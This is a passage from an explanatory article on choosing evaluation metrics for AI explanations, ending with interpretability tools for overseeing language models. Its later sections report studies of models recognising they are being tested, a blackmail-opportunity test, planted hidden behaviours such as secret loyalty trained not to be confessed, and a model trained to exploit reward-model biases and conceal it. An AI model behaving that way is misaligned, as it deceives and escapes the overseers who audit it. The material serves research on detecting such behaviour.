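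The ratings also show a gap in the available metrics. Uncertainty and translucence were among the highest-rated criteria overall, yet neither is one of the seven properties by which Dembinsky and colleagues sorted their 41 groups of metrics. An evaluator who picks from the existing metrics will probably leave both out. Compactness, by contrast, is among the easiest properties to measure, and Dembinsky and colleagues say it is often the most practical one for keeping explanations accessible, but both experts and crowd workers rated it near the bottom. They cared more about comprehensibility, for which the length of an explanation is only a proxy.

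### From a question to a set of metrics

No one source sets out a full procedure for choosing metrics, but the advice in several of them fits together.

1. State the question and the decision that depends on it. The workflow that Valerie Chen and Ameet Talwalkar describe on AIhub starts with a concrete use, worked out with people who know the field. "Should loan officers see reasons next to the score?" is concrete enough to test, and "Is SHAP trustworthy?" is not.
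2. Fix the type of explanation, because it determines which metrics apply. Dembinsky and colleagues find that 25 of their 41 groups suit feature attributions.
3. Choose a few properties according to the usage context, with the ratings from Liao and colleagues as a first guess. When in doubt, Dembinsky and colleagues advise putting faithfulness first.
4. Drop the metrics that the setting can't support. If the model is fixed, this removes most metrics at the top two of the five levels, which need an altered model or specially built data.
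5. Take several metrics that complement each other, and run them with different but reasonable settings. Metrics that share a flaw count as one, like the three compactness metrics that hardly ever disagreed in LATEC.
6. Add baselines. A metric needs a random explanation to compare with, and a user test needs a group that sees no explanation.
7. Write down which metric prevails if they conflict, and what result would lead to using no explanation at all, before computing anything.
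8. Test the few remaining methods with the intended users on the real task, if the claim or the decision is about usefulness.

The baselines in the sixth step can include tools that help people without explaining the model. Chen and Talwalkar report a study in which people matched documents, as a stand-in for conference organisers matching submitted papers to reviewers. Participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made significantly worse matches than those who saw only the model's score, although most found the highlights helpful. The researchers then tried highlighting similar passages in the two documents, without explaining the model, and this worked better than either the explanations or the score alone.

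Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the work in the last step over time. They propose testing once, with people, whether explanations that score higher on a property such as stability lead to better results on a particular task. If they do, later evaluations for the same task can rely more heavily on that metric. This might be worthwhile for a large lender that replaces its explanation method every few years, but it doesn't reduce the work for a single choice, because the test with people has to come first.

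### Weights and automatic selection

Several metrics produce several scores, and there is no agreed way to combine them. Liao and colleagues suggest using the importance ratings as weights. If $s_q(m)$ is method $m$'s score for property $q$ on a common scale and $w_q$ is the rating of that property, the weighted average is

$$S(m) = \frac{\sum_q w_q\, s_q(m)}{\sum_q w_q}$$

Suppose method A scores 0.8 for faithfulness, 0.8 for completeness and 0.4 for comprehensibility, and method B scores 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. If these scores are weighted by the experts' ratings for auditing, A averages 0.69 and B averages 0.66. With the experts' ratings for decision support, A averages 0.66 and B averages 0.68, so the choice of method depends on the usage context, as it should.

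But a weighted average lets one property make up for another. A method that scored 0.1 for faithfulness and 1 for the other two would get 0.67 for auditing and beat B, although it would be useless to an auditor. An evaluator can prevent this by first setting a minimum for faithfulness, then calculating the average only for methods that reach it.

Software can automate much of the work of choosing metrics. *Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) presents AutoXAI, a tool in which the user chooses the question to answer, the type of explanation and a weight for each property. AutoXAI finds the methods and metrics that fit, tunes each method's settings to get the best weighted score, and ranks the results. In the paper's example, a physician wants to know why a model predicts that a patient's diabetes will get worse. The explanations should be faithful (weight 2) because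 the stakes are high, stable (weight 1) because blood measurements are noisy, and compact (weight 0.5) because physicians have little time.

On a dataset of 442 patients with ten features each, LIME scored clearly higher than the other methods. Its score was 1.023 with one feature in the explanation, 1.019 with three and 0.963 with five. (The tool rescales the scores, so they can exceed 1.) This order depends heavily on the weight given to compactness. If the physician had chosen 0.4 instead of 0.5, the version with three features would have come first, and with a weight of zero, the version with five. Few people could say whether their weight for compactness should be 0.4 or 0.5. Cugny and colleagues sensibly let the physician look at explanations of several sizes and make the final choice of length.

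KernelSHAP did much worse, with a best score of −0.287, mainly because of its infidelity score. Cugny and colleagues suggest this happened because the model made little use of combinations of features. The metric's settings may also be part of the reason, since the tool measured infidelity by adding random noise, and Yeh and colleagues had proved that Shapley values are optimal for a different kind of change. On a second diabetes dataset, the two methods scored much closer together, and KernelSHAP was ahead when the explanations had five features.

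*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) presents a similar tool, ProtoScore, for methods that explain a model through typical examples, and cautions that users can misread its benchmark results. Such tools save a lot of work when there are many methods and settings to try. But AutoXAI tunes each method on the same metrics it uses to rank them, so users should also test the top-ranked method on a metric that wasn't used for tuning.

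### Simulated users

Evaluators can rule out poor explanation methods before involving users by simulating the users. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a program to stand in for the user. The evaluator collects cases for which the right answer is known and gives the program exactly what a person would see, such as the applicant's file, the model's output and the explanation. The program learns from some of the cases and then answers the rest. The evaluator repeats this for each explanation method and once without an explanation, then compares how often the program is right.

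Chen and colleagues compared the programs with people recruited online, 20 for each kind of explanation. In one task, they had to say whether the model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. In the other, they had to detect whether someone had damaged the training data by replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age. The table shows how often the programs and the people were right. (GAM is a type of model that adds up one curve per feature, and the curves serve as the explanation.)

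| Explanation | Raised feature: program | Raised feature: people | Damaged data: program | Damaged data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was the best choice for the first task and the worst of the three for the second, and the programs' results matched this both times. However, the programs' accuracy could not be used to estimate people's accuracy, since people were right about two-thirds of the time where a program was right every time. Small differences between programs also didn't predict differences between people. With SHAP, the program did slightly better on the first task than without an explanation, while people did slightly worse.

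In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the second fraud experiment. They trained programs on 1,000 orders and tested them on the 500 that the analysts had seen with each kind of explanation. The programs' dollar regret was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP and 10.3% with LIME, compared with 9.7% with the score alone. The margins of error overlapped, so, as with the analysts, no explanation method was clearly better than the score alone.

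Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence for simulated users. It is weak evidence, because a program that had learned nothing from the explanations would also have shown no difference. On individual orders, the programs predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's own score did. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are stronger evidence for simulation, because there were large differences to detect.

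Simulations also make it easier to try out other designs. When Martin and colleagues hid the order's 112 features and left only the score and the six features in the explanation, the program's regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%) but rose to 15.2% with LIME. With TreeInterpreter, a shorter screen might therefore save analysts time without losing much information, but only if they are willing to work without the rest of the order. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes replacing people with simulations as unrealistic for now, partly because cognitive biases affect human decisions.

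### Writing down what a metric can show

To choose metrics well, evaluators need to know what each one assumes and when it fails, but papers often leave this out. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose an Evaluation Card, a one-page form to accompany any new metric. Its twelve fields cover the metric's name, the properties it targets, the level of evaluation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, the models and data it suits, its assumptions, available software, evidence that it works, ways to cheat it, known failures, its relationship to other metrics, what to do when metrics disagree, and its limitations. They filled in a card for the deletion metric, and five of its entries are the most useful for choosing a metric.

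| Field | Entry for deletion |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Removing the top features lowers the output if the explanation is faithful, and the fill doesn't itself break the model |
| Gaming risk | A method could pick features whose removal makes the input look unnatural |
| Known failure | Correlated features can give a good explanation a bad score |
| Disagreement | Prefer deletion to insertion when the aim is to find features the model needs, as in a safety audit |
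| Limitations | Don't use deletion without insertion or a correction for unnatural inputs |

The example also shows that a card can easily mislead. It twice treats a high deletion score as good, but a low score is better under the definition by Petsiuk and colleagues. An evaluator who followed the card's wording could rank the methods in reverse order, and the form has no field for whether high or low scores are better. The advice to add insertion is also doubtful, because Picard and colleagues found that most of the insertion score comes from unnatural images, the problem insertion is supposed to correct.

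The form is meant for researchers who introduce a metric, but a lender could fill one in for each metric it plans to use. The entry on disagreement would be the most valuable, provided that the lender writes it before seeing any scores. For example, the lender could write, "If deletion and infidelity disagree, follow infidelity, because the letter tells applicants how much each factor counted." Colleagues can check that reason. If the lender wrote it after seeing the scores, it might only justify the method that someone already liked.

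### Choosing the settings after the results

The choice of fill can change which method scores best, so an evaluator who tries several fills can pick the winner. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared the gradient, LRP and KernelSHAP on a deletion-style metric where lower is better. On handwritten digits, with random noise as the fill, the gradient came first with 20.23, ahead of KernelSHAP (23.94) and LRP (25.19). With blurring as the fill, LRP came first with 19.31, and the gradient scored 22.96. Both fills are common in published work, so a reader who saw only one of these results would have no reason to suspect it.

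They then searched for settings that favoured each method in turn. They tried 18 combinations of ordinary choices, varying the number of pixels removed at a time, what replaced them, and whether to rescale the explanations first. On a set of small chest X-rays, each of the three methods scored best under at least one combination.

| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common choices | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
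| Picked to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Picked to favour the gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Picked to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

The manipulation did not always succeed. On ImageNet photographs, the gradient method still ranked first whichever method the settings were meant to favour, although its lead shrank to almost nothing.

Nobody has to intend any of this. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) points out that manipulation can be unintentional. A researcher might try a few settings, find that some give results that look wrong, and report the one that looks right. The choice among metrics offers the same freedom. Suppose two methods are equally good and each of five metrics is as likely to favour one as the other. If the metrics are independent, the chance that a particular method wins on at least one of them is

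$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 97\%$$

Real metrics overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a researcher who reports only the most favorable of five metrics will usually have a good result to report.

Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. With $M$ methods and a set $A$ of settings, let $R_a(m)$ be the number of methods that do better than $m$ under setting $a$. The score of method $m$ is then

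$$r(m) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \frac{R_a(m)}{M}$$

With three methods, this score runs from 0 for a method that always ranks first to 0.67 for one that always ranks last. Across their four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. The gradient also had the worst average on ImageNet, even though it ranked first there with the common choices, so results under one conventional setting can be a poor guide to results under others. Results varied a lot around these averages, and the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is too small to mean much. Someone also has to decide which settings are reasonable, and could manipulate that decision too.

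Averaging ranks across fills suits a general comparison of methods better than a fixed application. For the applicant with nine credit cards, method A won when the fill was zeros, and method B won when it was typical values. Their average ranks tie, which is the right result for a researcher with no reason to prefer either fill. The lender has a reason to prefer typical values, so it can use them alone and choose B, as long as it chose that fill before seeing which method would benefit.

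### A researcher with a new attribution method

A researcher and a hospital could start from the same list of metrics and choose very different ones. Suppose the researcher has invented a feature attribution method for image classifiers and wants to claim that it is more faithful than GradCAM and integrated gradients. The claim is about image classifiers in general, so the researcher needs many models and datasets, and can alter them freely. The hospital has bought a model that uses 30 measurements to estimate each patient's risk of deteriorating within a day. It has to decide whether to show doctors the three main reasons for each estimate next to the risk, and if so, whether to use LIME or KernelSHAP to produce them.

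| Metric | Researcher | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Keep, averaged over several fills | Keep, filled with values from real patients |
| Infidelity | Keep, with several kinds of change | Keep, with changes that occur in patients |
| Max-sensitivity | Keep, but only next to a faithfulness metric | Replace with a check of the three reasons |
| Repeatability | Keep if the method samples at random | Keep |
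| Running time | Keep | Set a limit |
| Number of features | Report without ranking | Drop, since the screen fixes it at three |
| Parameter randomization | Keep as a pass-or-fail check | Drop, since the vendor keeps the weights |
| Data with a known answer | Keep | Drop |
| ROAR | Drop | Drop |
| Agreement with people's annotations | Drop | Drop as a score |
| Performance on the real task | Drop, unless the paper claims usefulness | Keep, and let it decide |

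The researcher drops ROAR because it needs many training runs and favours blurry maps, which would give GradCAM an unfair advantage. Testing on data with a known answer, such as FunnyBirds, is a better use of the computing time. The researcher also drops agreement with human-drawn boxes, because it measures plausibility and the claim is about faithfulness. If the new method works by minimising infidelity, the researcher must drop that metric too, or at least not count it as evidence.

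Deletion and the known answers may disagree, so the researcher decides in advance to rely on the known answers for the cartoon birds, where the true importance of each part can be measured, and on deletion for photographs, where it can't. The researcher also decides to count the result as a tie unless the new method beats both rivals by more than chance on most of the datasets. Random explanations and an edge detector serve as controls.

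Moshkovitz and colleagues end their paper with a checklist for work on explainability: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a suitable test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. This researcher would fail the last item. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that possibly no paper will meet all five. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evidence should match the claim sets a reasonable limit. A paper that claims only greater faithfulness can skip testing with users, but then its introduction can't claim that the method helps doctors or builds trust.

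### A hospital with a fixed risk model

The hospital's usage context is decision support, and the physician's needs in the AutoXAI example are a good starting point. The screen has room for three reasons, which settles compactness. Stability matters because laboratory results vary a little from one test to the next, but max-sensitivity measures changes in the weights, which the doctors won't see. The hospital can instead vary each measurement within its known laboratory error and count how often the same three reasons appear. It should count only the cases where the estimated risk stays nearly the same, since a faithful explanation should change when the model's output does.

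The hospital sets two requirements before computing anything. A method has to beat at least 95 of 100 random orderings on deletion, and it has to keep the same three reasons in at least 85% of the repeated measurements. If both methods pass, the more faithful one goes forward. Suppose LIME has a deletion score of 0.31 and KernelSHAP 0.33, both far better than random, but LIME keeps its reasons in only 71% of the repeated measurements and KernelSHAP in 92%. The hospital would first increase the number of samples LIME takes, since random sampling may be causing the instability. If LIME still falls short of 85%, KernelSHAP goes forward even though LIME has the better deletion score. If the second requirement hadn't been written down beforehand, someone could have argued for either method.

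Doctors' opinions of the model's reasons should not count toward the score, because they measure plausibility. But if a reason surprises the doctors, such as the ward that ordered a test, the hospital should ask the vendor whether the model has a fault.

Simulated users are less helpful here than in the fraud case. The hospital has records of which patients deteriorated, but doctors treated many high-risk patients, and some recovered as a result. A program trained on these records would learn that some very sick patients were in no danger. The hospital could leave out patients who received urgent treatment, but the rest would be healthier than the patients doctors worry about most.

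The last step needs doctors in any case. *From Explainability to Action* (2025), on mental health screening, lists four things to measure in a clinical explanation: its fidelity, whether the intended user understands it, whether it improves diagnostic decisions, and whether it gives users the right amount of confidence in the model. Automatic metrics can measure only fidelity. To measure the other three, the hospital can show doctors past cases with clear outcomes, along with the risk alone, the risk and KernelSHAP's three reasons, or the risk and three random reasons. Some of these should be cases the model got badly wrong, because that is where misplaced confidence does harm. The hospital doesn't have to design this study from scratch. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar about reusable designs for such studies, with healthcare among its cases.

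The hospital should compare the value of the doctors' decisions with KernelSHAP's reasons and with the risk alone, counting a missed deterioration as worse than an unnecessary bedside visit and deducting for the extra reading time. Before recruiting anyone, it can calculate the most that the decisions could improve. If the doctors do no better with the reasons, the hospital should leave them off the screen, however good their deletion score.

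## Explanations of language models for science and for oversight

A hospital's risk model has 30 inputs, so three reasons can explain much of what it does. A large language model may process thousands of words, and the people who oversee it often want to know things that a list of influential words can't show, such as whether the model is treating a conversation as a test. Many researchers therefore try to explain the activity inside the model. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 31% were about concept-based explanations and 19% about models' internal mechanisms, compared with 18% about feature attribution.

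Researchers compare tools to find which one best describes model internals across many models, while an auditor needs to know whether a tool will help find what is wrong with one model before its release.

### From activity to features or text

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or part of a word. People can't read these numbers directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call the entries features and hope that each one matches a concept, such as "legal text". (These features are patterns inside the model, not inputs like an applicant's debt.) Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

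$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E) \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $h$ lists the strength of each feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the activation rebuilt from the features. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features.

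Suppose an activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, rebuild the activation exactly, and so does the third alone at strength 2. The strengths add up to 2.8 for the first two directions and 2 for the third, so the penalty is lower when only the third is used.

A newer kind of tool describes a language model's activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to write the description and a second, shortened copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They measure success by the fraction of variance in the activations that the reconstructions explain ($R^2$). A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

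A description can do well on this score without being true. The rate of false claims about the text the model had read was substantial, and it stayed about the same during training even as the reconstructions improved. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description cited a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had no such record for claims about the model's reasoning, which are usually the ones an auditor cares about.

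### Metrics for ranking the tools

Researchers have mostly compared sparse autoencoders on sparsity, meaning how few features are active at a time, and on how well they preserve the model's behaviour. A common metric for the latter replaces the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and measures its error at predicting the next word:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

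where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal error, $H^*$ its error with the rebuilt activations and $H_0$ its error with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is 0.95.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time. It would need only a separate entry for each activation, which would explain nothing. Their benchmark therefore adds other metrics. In one, a language model writes a description of a feature and then uses it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Another tests whether changing a few features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. Other researchers check whether a tool recovers something they already know about a model, such as the positions of the pieces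 in a model trained on chess, or the pathway through the network that carries out a task.

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs on eight metrics. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, was slightly worse at reconstruction than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and the scores for descriptions but made it harder to isolate a concept with most designs. No level of sparsity was best for every purpose. The researchers did not combine the metrics into one score, reasoning that users have different priorities and any set of weights would be arbitrary.

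Most of the added metrics are still proxies. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, tested six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and recommends dropping two. One of the two, spurious correlation removal, measures whether switching off a few features reduces a classifier's bias, such as a learned tendency to guess people's professions from their gender. Chanin created artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 autoencoders on them, and built another directly from the known features, which made it perfect by construction. It scored lower on this metric than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

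The other metric, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off one concept's features leaves other concepts intact. When Chanin repeated the test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, the scores varied widely. With 50 features switched off, the average score was 0.094, and two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for single runs to reliably tell them apart. With 500 features, both metrics fell during training, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

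The most reliable metric uses 113 datasets to measure how well a few features identify labelled concepts. Its average score was 0.800, and a difference of 0.008 was reliable. Yet even this metric did poorly at separating variants of the same design. Different metrics' rankings of four very different autoencoders had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for four similar ones. Researchers can use the benchmark to look for large differences between designs, but not to choose between small variations.

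Chanin's results weaken the case for the Matryoshka design but do not overturn it. The design led on five metrics, including the two that Chanin rejects. Chanin found no comparable fault in two of the others and did not test the fifth.

Researchers evaluate newer tools in much the same way. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. In the developers' own tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this result as preliminary. It helps a researcher choose between lenses but does not show whether an auditor would find more problems with the new one.

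### What an auditor has to count

A team that monitors a deployed model needs to know how many real problems a tool finds, how many false alarms it raises, how long the flags take to check, and how many of the problems a simpler method would have found. The team can't work out any of these from a reconstruction score. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a serious problem, and a tool flags 80 of these and 4% of the rest. That makes 3,996 false alarms, so only about one flag in 50 is real. At ten minutes each, the flags take 679 hours to check. If the team could have found 70 of the 80 problems by reading what the model wrote, the tool adds only ten, or one for every 68 hours of checking. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.4% would reduce this to eight hours.

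Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured something closer to what such a team needs. They searched for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test. They described the activations at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. As a control, they used 50 coding conversations from within Anthropic, which makes the model, and flagged two of them (4%). Both were about designing evaluations. With so few conversations, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 14%.

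On 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool flagged more than 5% of responses for suspicion of being tested, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Making the prompts more realistic either lowered the rate or left it unchanged. These results are good evidence that the tool detects something a reader of the output would miss. But on a test in which the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, reading the output revealed more suspicion than the tool did. The model voiced its suspicion in a small part of a long response, which the 50 points the tool checked often missed. A team would therefore want to use both methods.

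Sparse autoencoders have performed worse than simpler methods. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues on probes, which are classifiers trained on activations with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations beat probes built on autoencoder features, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. A team at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a safety-related task. In another study Chanin cites, prompting worked better than autoencoder features for steering a model's behaviour.

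SAEBench appears to contradict this because every autoencoder in it beat a probe on raw activations, but SAEBench let that probe use only as many of the activation's numbers as the autoencoder's probe could use features. This restriction makes sense for a researcher asking whether single features match concepts, but a monitoring team has no reason to limit its probe this way.

A probe requires labelled examples of the problem, but an auditor often doesn't know what the problem is. Sparse autoencoders and text descriptions don't need such examples, so they could be useful for an open-ended search for problems.

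### Looking for a planted flaw

Researchers test this kind of search by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether an auditor can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most conditions also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

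| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

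The three best tools don't use the model's internals. The five tools that use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents describing it and used the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group.

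These averages combine results that vary by behavior, which would matter to an auditor worried about a particular one. Petri's summaries lowered the agent's overall success rate, but they raised the number of attempts in which it detected excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64. For a planted concern with animal welfare, they lowered the number from 60 to 37.

Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate useful output from noise, or had the evidence but didn't reach the right hypothesis. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap with their decision-theoretic framework, which compares what an explanation makes possible with what its users achieve. The task was to judge whether a small model's training data had included toxic comments, using the model's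 most important autoencoder features. An ideal reasoner gained almost everything it could from the top three features. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, simulated a human judge. Its accuracy didn't improve with one or two features, and rose by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five. The features contained much more useful information than the simulated judge extracted, so training the user might help more than improving the autoencoder, though people might use the features differently.

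Text descriptions did better in an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The target model had learned from documents about a fabricated research paper that the system scoring its answers had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with the text tool identified this root cause more often than agents without it, and could do so without seeing the training data. In earlier work, agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded only when the autoencoder's training data included the fabricated documents.

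This result is promising, but it comes from a single model. It also depended on which layer the researchers studied, since a tool trained on a later layer did not reveal the root cause. The researchers had extended an existing grading rule to give credit for evidence from the model's internals because the old rule undervalued it, but this change favours tools that supply such evidence.

The scoring in AuditBench also does not penalise false reports. The agent was told that every model had a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses did not lower its score. An auditor who reported ten suspected flaws in a sound model would waste a lot of engineers' time. The test would be more informative if it included some unaltered models and counted the false reports.

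A more basic problem is that testing a tool on a model with a planted flaw is an ex-situ test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures tools by how much they help an AI agent, warns that results can vary with how researchers planted the behaviour. Nobody has established whether a tool that finds planted behaviours also finds those that arise on their own. In one natural case, after incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment that severe. This is discouraging for audits in general, but it isn't evidence against any particular tool.

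### Practical tasks and scientific understanding

Evidence that these methods lead to useful action is scarce outside audits too. Sanchez and Yu graded two methods for explaining language models under TRUST, their scheme of five tiers of evidence, and neither received the top grade on any tier. One of them, CD-T, finds the parts of a model that contribute most to an output. When researchers applied it to a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports, urologists found the words it highlighted medically relevant. But these parts describe a flow of computation, which a doctor can't easily translate into a clinical reason. The other, SPEX, finds combinations of words that affect an output together. The main evidence for its relevance was overlap with words that people had marked, but they had marked separate words, not combinations. Neither method had led to an action that someone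 then tested.

A third method, generative causal testing, did receive the top grade for such tests. It uses a language model to propose what a region of the human brain responds to, generates stories meant to activate that region, and checks the response in a scanner. The explanation it tests is about the brain, so the grade is little evidence that the method would help someone overseeing a language model.

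Results like these have led some researchers to judge their tools by practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how their team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on them by experiment. The argument for testing tools on practical tasks is strong where a simple alternative exists. Researchers could keep improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without noticing that logistic regression performed better on the task, because those scores don't compare the two methods.

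Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work, and now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that engineers need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents. Another is that people may soon learn less from models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey says this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The UK's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring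 in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

The main objection to testing on today's tasks is that it will undervalue research that pays off on tasks nobody has thought of yet. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to show that most explanation methods are useful to users, but they exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. They also argue that good foundations may bring larger and more lasting advances than a series of small improvements. Lindsey's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

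A case from the development of Claude Opus 4.6 supports this reply. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The text descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses. A benchmark of known tasks would probably not have included this problem.

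The reply is a good reason to fund research that has no immediate use, but it doesn't show that a tool is ready for oversight. The Russian case was persuasive because the researchers found the faulty data and could check it without relying on the descriptions. A monitoring team can rarely confirm each flag that conclusively, so before relying on a tool, the team needs to know how often it misses problems and raises false alarms on the team's own model.
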